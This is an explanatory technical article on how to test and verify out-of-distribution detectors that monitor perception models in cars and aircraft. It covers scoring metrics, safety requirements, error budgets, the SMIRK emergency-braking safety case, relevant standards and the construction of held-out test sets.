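# Testing and Verifying Out-of-Distribution Detectors as Safety Components

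## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it can fail

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that runs beside a trained machine-learning model and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the model's training data. Engineers add one because such models tend to fail without any outward sign. A neural network that sorts images into ten categories will put any image, even television static, into one of the ten, and will often assign that category a high probability. This hardly matters in a photo app, but in a car or an aircraft the model's output may feed into the steering or landing guidance, so another component must catch the inputs for which the model should not be trusted.

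*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term "out-of-distribution detection" to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It also credits that paper with an easy way to test detectors, which is to take two existing image collections, treat one as in-distribution and the other as out-of-distribution, and measure how well a score separates them.

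### One camera frame

In a car with a forward camera, for example, the monitored model (the perception model that the detector checks) marks the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs in each frame. The detector takes the same frame, or some of the numbers the model computed while processing it, and calculates a single score. A higher score means a less familiar input. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the frame and raises an alarm. Otherwise, the model's output goes to the planning software unchanged.

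The response to an alarm depends on the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, mentions calling a human operator or switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. A car might slow down or briefly ignore the camera. The alarm helps only if the fallback works and starts in time.

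A familiar, or in-distribution, input comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. An outlier is an input that the detector should reject, and the term covers two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the scene looks different but keeps its meaning, as when a model trained on daytime pictures receives one taken at night. The model may well still classify it correctly. In a semantic shift, the contents change, as when a model trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. The model cannot classify this picture correctly because "airplane" is not among its possible outputs. Near outliers, which resemble the training data, are usually harder to detect than far ones. An example is an unknown breed of animal among known ones.

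Under covariate shift, there is no natural threshold beyond which an input counts as an outlier. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Testers have to decide which brightness levels the detector should reject, and those who decide differently will report different results for the same detector.

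### Misses, false alarms and ten invented scores

A detector fails when it accepts an outlier as familiar (a miss) or rejects a familiar input (a false alarm). False alarms are visible, for example when a car brakes for no reason and the driver complains, but a miss goes unnoticed unless the model's output then causes trouble. For safety-critical uses, Hodge and colleagues prioritize few misses over a good average score, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it.

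Suppose a tester runs ten frames through a detector that scores each one from 0 to 100. The five familiar frames get 5, 12, 20, 31 and 58. The five outliers get 18, 45, 66, 79 and 93.

| The detector rejects scores above | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 (scores 20, 31, 58) | 0 |
| 40 | 1 (score 58) | 1 (score 18) |
| 60 | 0 | 2 (scores 18, 45) |
| 70 | 0 | 3 (scores 18, 45, 66) |

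No threshold, either in the table or between its rows, avoids both missed outliers and false alarms. The outlier with a score of 18 scores lower than three familiar frames, so any threshold that catches it also flags those three frames by mistake. Avoiding both errors would require a scoring method that better separates outliers from familiar frames.

Researchers mostly report metrics that don't require choosing a row. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more unfamiliar score than a random familiar input. The five outliers and five familiar frames make 25 such pairs. The three highest outliers each score higher than all five familiar frames, the outlier at 45 scores higher than four, and the one at 18 scores higher than two. The AUROC is therefore 21 out of 25,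 or 0.84. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

FPR95 is the share of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. In this example the detector must accept all five familiar frames, because four would be only 80%. That raises the threshold to 58, so the detector also accepts the outliers at 18 and 45, and FPR95 is 40%. The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Familiar inputs are the positives, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector misses. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this definition, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. Other papers set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and report the share of familiar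 inputs rejected, which is 60% for the same ten frames. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers using one definition cite papers using the other without mentioning the difference, so FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable.

The two measures can also diverge. If the outlier at 18 moves down to 8 and the one at 45 moves up to 70, AUROC stays at 0.84 while FPR95 halves to 20%, but catching the one outlier still missed now means accepting four false alarms instead of three. Real results can diverge too. On one pairing of image collections in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, the older confidence score had a high AUROC of 0.953 but still let through 34.7% of the outliers at the FPR95 setting.

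Neither number gives the threshold that a vehicle needs. A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, according to Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, but somebody still has to find it. They first tried a standard method, choosing the threshold that maximised F1 (a common balance between catching errors and raising few false alarms) on a tuning set. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every image in the evaluation set, which catches every error but leaves the system with no images to act on.

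### Where the score comes from

The easiest score to compute is the model's own output confidence. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities and treated a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This probability is a poor measure of confidence. Random noise fed into a classifier of handwritten digits got an average top probability of 91%. But real digits tended to get even higher values, and the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this score measures doubt about which familiar label fits rather than whether any label fits. A classifier of cars and trucks may label a dog as a truck with high confidence, while a blurry vehicle that could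 be either a car or a truck triggers a false alarm. A test of such a detector therefore needs both ambiguous familiar images and outliers that the model labels with confidence.

Other detectors measure distance in the model's internal features, the list of numbers it computes just before its output. The common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

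Here e(x) is the feature list for input x, μ_c is its average over the training images of class c, and Σ measures how widely familiar inputs spread in each direction, so a difference counts for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. This distance score can fail because a model learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. In a second experiment, they kept only the 32 feature directions that best exposed one collection of outliers. This improved detection of that collection but worsened detection of the others, so tuning a detector on known outliers may make it worse at catching other kinds.

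A reconstruction score can be computed without the monitored model. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, is trained on familiar images, and the detector scores each new frame by the difference between the original and the copy. Unfamiliar frames are meant to be rebuilt badly, but some are rebuilt well, so the detector can miss them. Hodge and colleagues report that the method is less accurate near the boundary of the training distribution, where combining it with the Mahalanobis distance can help. Tests of the method should therefore focus on outliers near that boundary.

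Box monitors are the crudest of these detectors. In the simplest version, developers run the training images through the model and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a chosen layer. These ranges form a box, and a new input whose values fall outside it triggers the alarm. More refined versions group the training images first and draw several smaller boxes. The monitor outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold to tune and no meaningful AUROC, and testers count misses and false alarms directly. One unusual training image can make a box much larger. When Guérin and colleagues left out the training images that the model got wrong, the share of model errors caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no change in precision. The gain was small but consistent across their 54 test scenarios.

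### Three regions that people confuse

In the claim "the system is outside its domain", the word "domain" can mean at least three things. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions, such as roads, weather, light and speed, under which the system should work. The training distribution is what the training data actually covers. The model's scope, a term from Guérin and colleagues, is the set of inputs on which the model gives the correct answer.

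Hodge and colleagues distinguish three cases using a traffic sign reader built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD), so the system was not designed to read it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside the ODD, but in a part that the training data hardly covers. A third sign is in the training data, but the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign. A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the first two signs. It has no basis for rejecting the third, which resembles the training data, even though the model misreads it.

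Guérin and colleagues measured how much that last gap matters by simulating a perfect detector, which is easy when the tester already knows which images are outliers. They tried 27 sets of outliers on two networks. Even in the most favorable case, where the outliers were new classes of object, the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the model's errors in most experiments, because those errors fell on in-distribution images, which an OOD detector is not meant to flag. It let through more under covariate shifts and deliberate attacks.

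Conversely, an unfamiliar input may be harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should drive just as well under a black ceiling, but neural-network methods often produce high uncertainty estimates there.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) assigns one kind of monitor to each region and tests all three on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor applies rules to data from other sensors to check whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range specified for a landing approach. The OOD monitor looks only at the image and rejects it if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training set. The out-of-model-scope monitor,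 here a box monitor, checks the model's internal values for signs of an error. On this strict division, most of what the literature calls OOD detection (confidence scores, feature distances, boxes) is out-of-model-scope monitoring, because it depends on the model's processing as well as on the input. Usage has not settled, however, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" to mean that the internal features on which the prediction should rest are absent.

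In the runway test, the model without monitors made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 images. With all three monitors in series, errors still got through on 10.5% of images, and the monitors rejected correct answers on another 31.1%, nearly two in five of the model's correct answers. These results are less discouraging given that the OOD monitor was deliberately simple and that some of the rejected answers came from images outside the ODD, which the specification requires the monitors to reject. Even so, Dario and colleagues judge the remaining availability too low for a safety-critical system. They also found that the three monitors caught largely different errors, which is a reasonable argument for using all three.

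### Why the detector needs evidence of its own

Safety engineers have long paired a complicated component that does the work with a second one that checks it and can overrule it, a pattern they call doer and checker. The pattern is useful when the checker is simple enough to verify thoroughly, because the system can then tolerate a doer that nobody fully understands. A rule such as "reject if the aircraft is more than four degrees off the approach path" is simple enough to verify this way, but most OOD detectors are not. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that many of the best detectors are themselves learned from data and, because they act as checkers, call for more rigour than the models they monitor.

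Test results for the monitored model are not evidence about the detector. A test showing that the sign reader gets 99% of familiar signs right doesn't show how the detector handles a sign from outside the training data. The detector's failures are also unlikely to be independent of the model's. A detector that reads the model's internal features will miss differences that those features don't capture. In the experiment with the dogs, the distance score relied on the same features that had failed to separate dogs from cats. If a safety argument multiplies the model's failure rate by the detector's miss rate as though the two were unrelated, the result will be too optimistic for cases where both fail together.

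Developers also cannot infer safety from the detector's accuracy alone, though Hodge and colleagues found a number of papers that do. AUROC gives a missed plastic bag the same weight as a missed pedestrian. Developers have to analyze the vehicle and its hazards to determine what the detector must catch, how often, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Cheng and colleagues want these written down as formal requirements on the detector.

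## From a safety goal to a requirement that can be tested

A requirement on a detector has to be specific enough for a test to show that the detector violates it. "Reject unfamiliar inputs" is too vague because it doesn't specify which inputs count as unfamiliar or how many the detector may let through. Cheng and colleagues start from the goal of keeping the whole system's error rate inside the ODD below a limit, ε_err, and then work out what the detector has to do for the system to meet it.

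### Four requirements, two of them on the detector

Let A be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, D the set of inputs inside the ODD, and C the set of inputs on which the monitored model is certain of its prediction. The four requirements are then:

1. A ⊆ D. Every input that the detector accepts lies inside the ODD. If the ODD excludes snow, the detector must not accept a picture of a snowy road.
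2. If the model is uncertain and the system reports "uncertain", that report counts as a correct output.
3. If the model is certain, its predictions are wrong at a rate below ε_err.
4. A ⊆ C. Every input that the detector accepts is one on which the model is certain.

Requirements 2 and 3 together imply the system-level goal, because the report counts as correct when the model is uncertain, and the error rate is below the limit when the model is certain. But neither requirement constrains the detector. Requirement 4 does, by ruling out cases where the model is uncertain about an input that the detector scores as close to the training data.

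Testers can check the two containments separately, because neither depends on how D and C overlap. A single accepted picture of snow disproves the first, but no number of passed tests can prove either, because each is a claim about every possible input. In practice, testers can only support the statistical claim that violations are rarer than some stated rate. Cheng and colleagues suggest using hypothesis tests for this, then combining the confidence from each test with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for merging degrees of belief from separate pieces of evidence.

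A detector that rejects everything satisfies both containments, because the set of inputs it accepts is empty and the empty set is contained in every set. Developers therefore have to add their own limit on false alarms. The FPR95 setting that researchers often report would be a poor choice for a car, because it rejects 5% of familiar inputs. With a camera that takes ten frames per second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average.

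### Why the score need not be a probability

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. To measure the mismatch, researchers often compute the expected calibration error, sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's confidence with its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues argue that a safety component does not need a low calibration error. It may be enough to show that the model's error rate on accepted inputs is below ε_err at the chosen threshold.

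Suppose a detector accepts 100,000 test inputs and the model is wrong on eight of them. The measured error rate is 0.008%, whether or not the detector's scores are calibrated. If the developers squared the threshold and every score, all of them positive, the detector would make the same decisions, but the scores would lose any match with probabilities. Good calibration also doesn't imply safety. A model that gives every prediction 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it is wrong on three inputs in ten.

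The error rate on accepted inputs depends on the mix of inputs in the test, so a rate measured on sunny roads may not hold in the rain. Calibration wouldn't solve this, because a model calibrated on sunny roads can lose its calibration in the rain.

### Three practical difficulties

Testers first need a population to sample from. Cheng and colleagues propose using all the data that a fleet with the same sensors records over a long period, such as a year. The data must include conditions outside the ODD, or the test cannot reveal whether the detector wrongly accepts them. Carmakers can collect such data by first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners use in all reasonable situations. They can later upgrade the cars to automated driving with a narrower ODD.

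Certainty is harder to define. The model's confidence is not enough to decide whether an input belongs in C, because models are sometimes confident and wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest checking that the model is correct on the input p and also on randomly perturbed copies p + δ, where the perturbation δ is no larger than some Δ. This is related to randomized smoothing, a defense against deliberately manipulated inputs. Testers can compute this label, but somebody has to choose Δ, and a larger Δ moves more inputs out of C. Small random changes to the pixels also reveal little about how well the model would perform from a new viewing angle.

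The last difficulty is that developers may write an ODD that no image-based detector can enforce. If the ODD is "Munich", a standard detector is unlikely to tell a street there from one in another German city. Cheng and colleagues recommend specifying attributes of the scene, such as the weather or the features of pedestrians. Satellite positioning would show whether the system is in Munich without using images, so developers can assign part of requirement 1 to a simpler component.

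### What counts as a correct alarm

Researchers disagree about which inputs a detector should reject. On one view, it should reject any input from outside the training distribution. On the other, which Guérin and colleagues defend, it should reject only inputs on which the monitored model fails. The choice changes the labels of two kinds of test image:

| Test image | Correct response if unfamiliarity counts | Correct response if model failure counts |
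|---|---|---|
| Familiar, model right | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar, model wrong | Accept | Reject |
| Shifted, model right | Reject | Accept |
| Shifted, model wrong | Reject | Reject |

The third row is empty when the shift is a new class of object, but it can contain most of the test set when the shift is fog, blur or a change in brightness.

Guérin and colleagues argue, in part, that "outside the training distribution" has no clear meaning for images. They cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new samples in such high-dimensional data almost never fall between the training examples. Strictly speaking, then, only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. Asking people to decide doesn't help much, because images that are difficult for people aren't necessarily difficult for a network. Model failure, by contrast, is easy to establish on a labeled test set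 by running the model and comparing its output with the right answer.

They also showed that the choice of label affects which detector looks best. They compared six detectors across 54 combinations of outlier set and network, once with each kind of label. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of model errors but had no such lead at catching outliers. A developer who picked a detector from the outlier results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

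Labels based on model failure also have drawbacks. They apply to only one version of one model, so testers have to recompute them after every retraining. They also depend on what counts as a failure. In the runway tests of Dario and colleagues, the area shared by the model's box and the true runway box had to be at least 0.7 of the total area the two boxes covered. A threshold of 0.5 would have changed some labels from "reject" to "accept".

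It is also unclear whether a right answer on an unfamiliar input should be trusted. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives an example with two features that can each take the value A or B. The training data contains the combinations AA, AB and BA, but not BB. Under labels based on model failure, a detector should not reject BB if the model handles it well. A cautious engineer might still want the alarm, because a few correct answers are weak evidence about a combination that was absent from the training data.

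The runway tests show how much the verdict on a monitor can depend on whether it should reject every noisy image or only those on which the model fails. Dario and colleagues added mild random noise to the test images, and the model failed on 31.9% of them. Their simple OOD monitor, which checks image properties such as brightness, rejected 99.8% of the noisy images, which is close to perfect by the first criterion. By the second, it caught practically all the failures but also rejected nearly every image that the model got right, and these false alarms made up 67.9% of all the noisy images. The box monitor caught only about one failure in eight. On the original images, the box monitor did better than the OOD monitor, catching almost as many errors while rejecting fewer than half as many correct answers.

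Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That is a reasonable defense, but it depends on how often noise occurs on real flights, which the test set doesn't show.

The two kinds of label support different claims. To show that the detector keeps the system inside its ODD, testers need to know which images lie outside the ODD, including those the model gets right. Showing that few errors get through requires knowing which images the model gets wrong. Recording both facts for every test image allows both checks and takes little extra work once the images have correct answers attached.

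### A budget for undetected errors

Suppose that a car meets a shifted input once per 1,000 km, that the model errs on 20% of these inputs, and that the safety target is at most one undetected error per million km. In a million kilometers the car meets 1,000 shifted inputs, and the model errs on 200 of them. The detector may let one of those 200 through, or 0.5%. As a formula:

allowed miss rate = target ÷ (shift rate × model error rate) = 10⁻⁶ ÷ (10⁻³ × 0.2) = 0.005

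The result is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If the model actually errs on 40% of shifted inputs, the allowance halves to 0.25%. The budget covers only shifted inputs, so errors on familiar inputs need a separate allowance.

The 0.5% applies to inputs on which the model errs, but a test report is more likely to give the miss rate over all shifted inputs. Suppose a test set representative of road conditions has 1,000 shifted inputs, and the model gets 200 of them wrong. A detector that accepts five of the 1,000 has an overall miss rate of 0.5% and seems to meet the target. But if all five are among the 200 errors, it misses 2.5% of the errors, and the car has five undetected errors per million km. This is a realistic worry because the detector and the model tend to fail on the same inputs.

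A detector can also meet the target with a high average miss rate. If it accepts 400 of the 800 harmless inputs and one of the 200 errors, its average miss rate is 40.1%, but it lets through only one error per million km. To guarantee the target from the average alone, a developer would have to assume that every accepted input is an error, which requires an average of 0.1% or lower.

Even a miss rate measured only on model errors can mislead if the test set has the wrong mix of shifts. Suppose the detector catches every error caused by fog but misses half of those caused by fallen cargo, and that cargo causes 1% of the errors in the test set but 10% of those on the road. The measured miss rate is then 0.5%, but the true rate is 5%, and the car has ten undetected errors per million km. The developer therefore needs a miss rate for each important kind of shift and an estimate of how often each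 kind occurs. Demonstrating a miss rate of 0.5% for even one kind takes hundreds of independent model errors.

The budget also counts encounters, whereas most test sets count images. A mattress in view for three seconds gives thirty nearly identical frames. Safety depends on whether the alarm came early enough for the car to respond, and the requirement has to define "early enough".

### SMIRK, a published safety case

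*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a machine-learning component that includes an OOD detector. SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians, and it runs only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of documentation, from requirements to test results.

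The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might overlook a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake, or it might brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the driver could do almost nothing to counteract. The team calls the second hazard ghost braking, and the out-of-distribution detector exists to prevent it. The detector's requirement is that SMIRK must reject any false positive that "does not resemble the training data". This requirement sets no numerical limit, but a related one limits false detections to 0.1% of images within 80 m.

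When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, the model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the detector checks the image, and SMIRK brakes only if the detector accepts it. A false alarm is therefore dangerous, because rejecting the image can stop the car from braking for a real pedestrian. SMIRK also never rechecks an object once the detector has rejected it.

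The detector is an autoencoder that compresses its input by 96.66% and scores it by the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The team first fed it the whole camera frame. That worked for large changes such as nightfall, but a small object on the road changed the score too little. They got the best results by cutting out the region where the model had found a pedestrian and stretching it to a standard shape. Even then, the scores were unreliable at close range, so they switched the detector off for objects nearer than 10 m.

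The threshold of 0.004 is roughly the value at which the number of rejected images equaled the number of outliers in the validation data. This rule is practical, but it isn't based on a tolerable rate of ghost braking per kilometer. Equal numbers also don't ensure that the rejected images are the outliers.

The team used five simple shapes to represent everything that isn't a pedestrian: cylinders during development, spheres and cones for internal tests, and cubes and pyramids for the final verification, which engineers from a separate company carried out. The team also split the simulated pedestrians between these stages, so the people in the verification images had not appeared in training. The tests don't show how well results with these shapes apply to real objects.

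| Images with an error | Model alone | Model and detector |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test: false detections within 80 m | 444 | 13 |
| Internal test: overlooked pedestrians within 50 m | 173 | 193 |
| Verification: false detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Verification: overlooked pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |

The model alone exceeded the 0.1% limit on false detections in both tests, at 0.42% and 0.21%. With the detector, the rates fell to 0.012% and 0.015%. The detector rejected every shape, and most of the remaining false detections were pedestrians around whom the model had drawn a poorly fitting box. SMIRK also passed its tests in the simulator. It braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, avoiding a collision in 23, and never braked for a shape.

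As the last row of the table shows, the detector raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2% in the verification data. The limit was 7%, so SMIRK still passed. (One of the published tables gives 2,972 instead of 2,927, but the drop in correct detections matches the lower figure.)

Of the 2,762 additional overlooked pedestrians, 2,546 were in the images of men, and the only man in the verification data was a construction worker. The training images contained men in casual and business clothes but no construction workers. The model had recognized him correctly in those images, but the detector overrode it, which took away the braking signal for a person on the road. These alarms were correct if the detector is supposed to flag unfamiliar inputs, but false if it is supposed to flag model failures. A requirement to reject whatever "does not resemble the training data"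 does not by itself distinguish unfamiliar pedestrians, such as construction workers, from unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones.

Work published since then offers methods that a newer safety case could use. Dario and colleagues measure the errors each monitor catches, the errors it lets through and the correct answers it rejects, each as a share of all images. The share of errors let through, once converted from a per-image to a per-kilometer rate, is close to what the budget limits. Hodge and colleagues write that a safety case must also cover the years after deployment, so the system has to keep checking that its requirements hold and log any violation that would invalidate the argument. SMIRK has no such operating record because it is a simulator demonstration.

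### What standards and regulators ask for

In the automotive industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough, as when a perception model misclassifies an object. The preliminary 2019 version of SOTIF, as described in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), sorts situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. Developers are to find unknown hazards and then reduce all the hazards they know about.

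Borg and colleagues, also writing before the final standard, describe a process in which developers verify that the system meets its requirements in known hazardous scenarios. Developers then look for unknown hazardous scenarios, estimate how likely the system is to encounter them, and decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks.

Henriksson and colleagues argue that this process should lead developers to require an OOD detector, because driving in surroundings too different from the training data is a major hazard. They infer this requirement from the process and do not quote it from the standard. According to Borg and colleagues, standards such as SOTIF set high-level requirements for a safety case and leave each organization to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The developer of a detector therefore has to choose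 the outliers, the threshold and the acceptable miss rate, and defend each choice.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation when Borg and colleagues wrote. ISO published it in 2024. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a preliminary document that ISO must turn into a full standard within six years or withdraw, so the contents of ISO/PAS 8800 may still change.

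*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that distinguishes three things to monitor while a system runs: the model's input, its output and its "situation representation", meaning its internal picture of the scene. The paper notes that established methods exist for the first two but not for the internal picture. A developer who wants to monitor that has to devise a method and show that it works. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, includes both OOD detection and the validation of uncertainty estimates in its safety assessment of neural networks.

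Binding rules are still being developed. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It opened them to three months of public consultation in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The lack of suitable methods may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of rules. In 2022, Valentin found it unclear which techniques could both meet the safety standards of a field like aviation and be practical to apply. The runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested in 2026 rejected too many correct answers to resolve that question.

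## Building test sets from real images the model has not seen

The detector in SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid in its final test. A team that wants to know whether a detector would also reject a mattress or a deer needs photographs of mattresses and deer, and nobody may have used those photographs to train or tune the detector. Such a collection is a held-out shift set. Building one takes six steps:

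1. List the familiar classes and write rules for doubtful cases.
2. Choose a source of outliers.
3. Remove every image that contains a familiar object.
4. Grade the outliers by how closely they resemble the training data.
5. Split the images by independent unit, such as the street or the recording, so that no scene appears on both sides.
6. Lock the set, so that developers can't adjust the detector to it.

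The third step has caused the most trouble. In one popular collection of supposedly unfamiliar images, well over half contained something the model had learned to recognize.

### What counts as familiar

The list of familiar classes usually comes from the training set. Cityscapes, a collection of labeled street images mostly from German cities, has 19 classes that researchers use for evaluation, including road, person, car and bicycle. The class names alone don't determine whether a rickshaw counts as a car. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for finding unfamiliar objects in street images, labels whatever fits a Cityscapes class definition as normal and whatever doesn't as an anomaly, and leaves ambiguous regions out of the scoring. Under this rule, a car in an unusual color is normal. Another task in the benchmark avoids the question of familiarity by requiring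 detectors to find any object on the road.

More classes create more doubtful cases. ImageNet-1k, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, and its orangutan class carries the scientific name of only the Bornean species. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, still refused to use Sumatran orangutans as outliers, because the everyday word covers both species. They accepted the northern elephant seal as an outlier, since zoologists don't count it as a sea lion.

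Rules like these make the test fair, because they exclude doubtful cases instead of counting them as misses. But the test then doesn't measure how the detector handles doubtful cases, such as rickshaws, which a car will still encounter on the road.

### Where the outliers come from

A team can withhold a class it already has, for example by removing all bicycles from the training data, training the model on the rest and testing the detector on bicycles. The outliers then come from the same cameras and streets as the familiar images, so the detector can tell them apart only by their contents. The team has to find every image that contains a bicycle, remove it or mask the bicycle, and train a new model for each withheld class. The tested detector also differs slightly from the one that will go into the car, and the method covers only things that somebody has already thought to label.

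Borrowing another dataset takes much less work, and Hendrycks and Gimpel made this method popular. However, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that borrowed images can introduce a covariate shift, meaning that they differ in more than the objects they show. A detector may then score well by reacting to a different camera or photographic style, which would not help it detect an unfamiliar object seen through the usual camera. Borrowed images may also contain familiar objects.

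The third option is to collect real photographs of hazards, either by placing objects on a road and photographing them or by searching for pictures that other people took. These images look most like what a car would encounter, but collecting them is slow and the sets are small. Staged sets are also limited to objects that the team thought of and could carry.

### Obstacles on real roads

LostAndFound is a set of obstacle images from German streets, recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes. Its labels treated children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training data and adults counted as normal. A detector that accepted a child as a familiar pedestrian therefore earned a miss. Chan and colleagues removed the images of children and bicycles, along with those that had invalid labels, and call the remainder LostAndFound-NoKnown. They also built two new sets:

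| Test set | Images | Scenes | Kinds of object | Conditions | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 1,203 | 13 | 9 | clear | Germany |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 12 | 7 | clear | Germany |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 26 | clear, snow | worldwide |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 31 | clear, snow, night | Switzerland, Germany |

RoadAnomaly21 consists of pictures from the web, each showing at least one object that Cityscapes lacks, such as an animal or an odd vehicle. The object can be anywhere in the picture and covers between 0.5% and 40% of it. RoadObstacle21 combines new photographs of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road ahead with 105 images from earlier work. These obstacles cover 0.1% of the picture on average, which in a two-megapixel image is the area of a square about 45 pixels wide.

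LostAndFound has the most images of the four but far fewer kinds of object than either new set. Its images are closely spaced frames from a few videos, about 93 per scene. RoadObstacle21 has much more varied objects, but its eight scenes cover even fewer places than LostAndFound does.

Chan and colleagues also collected 85 images taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their numerical experiments because the shift was too great. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing methods on unfamiliar objects, but a carmaker whose ODD includes snow at night would need results on such images.

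### The same classes in other cities

A held-out set can also contain the same classes but come from a different place. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) tested three networks that had been trained on Cityscapes to assign a class to every pixel. The test images came from four datasets: Cityscapes itself, KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, Audi's A2D2 from southeastern Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel. They used GPS data to confirm that the images were taken in other cities. The relevant part of BDD100K had no location data, so they recovered it by matching image identifiers with another part of the dataset.

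Their detector applies the Mahalanobis distance to the network's output for each pixel, so it can reject parts of an image. As an example of a safety requirement, they demanded a risk of at most 15% on the accepted pixels while the detector accepts at least 50% of all pixels. Risk here is one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions (their shared area divided by the total area they cover). The network that did best outside Cityscapes, DeepLab with a ResNet-101 backbone, gave these results:

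| Evaluation set | Images | Overlap without detector | Pixels accepted at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation part | 500 | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, training part | 49,004 | 76.1% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 12,276 | 74.7% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 41,277 | 68.8% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 3,281 | 57.5% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 362 | 57.3% | 0.07% |

On the American and Israeli images, the detector could meet the risk limit only by rejecting almost everything. With PSPNet, one of the other networks, a stricter threshold increased the risk on several sets because the detector rejected correct pixels before wrong ones. PSPNet had the best overlap of the three networks on Cityscapes, at 82.5%, but fell to 46.9% on the American images, so a team that chose its network using familiar data would have picked the wrong one for driving abroad.

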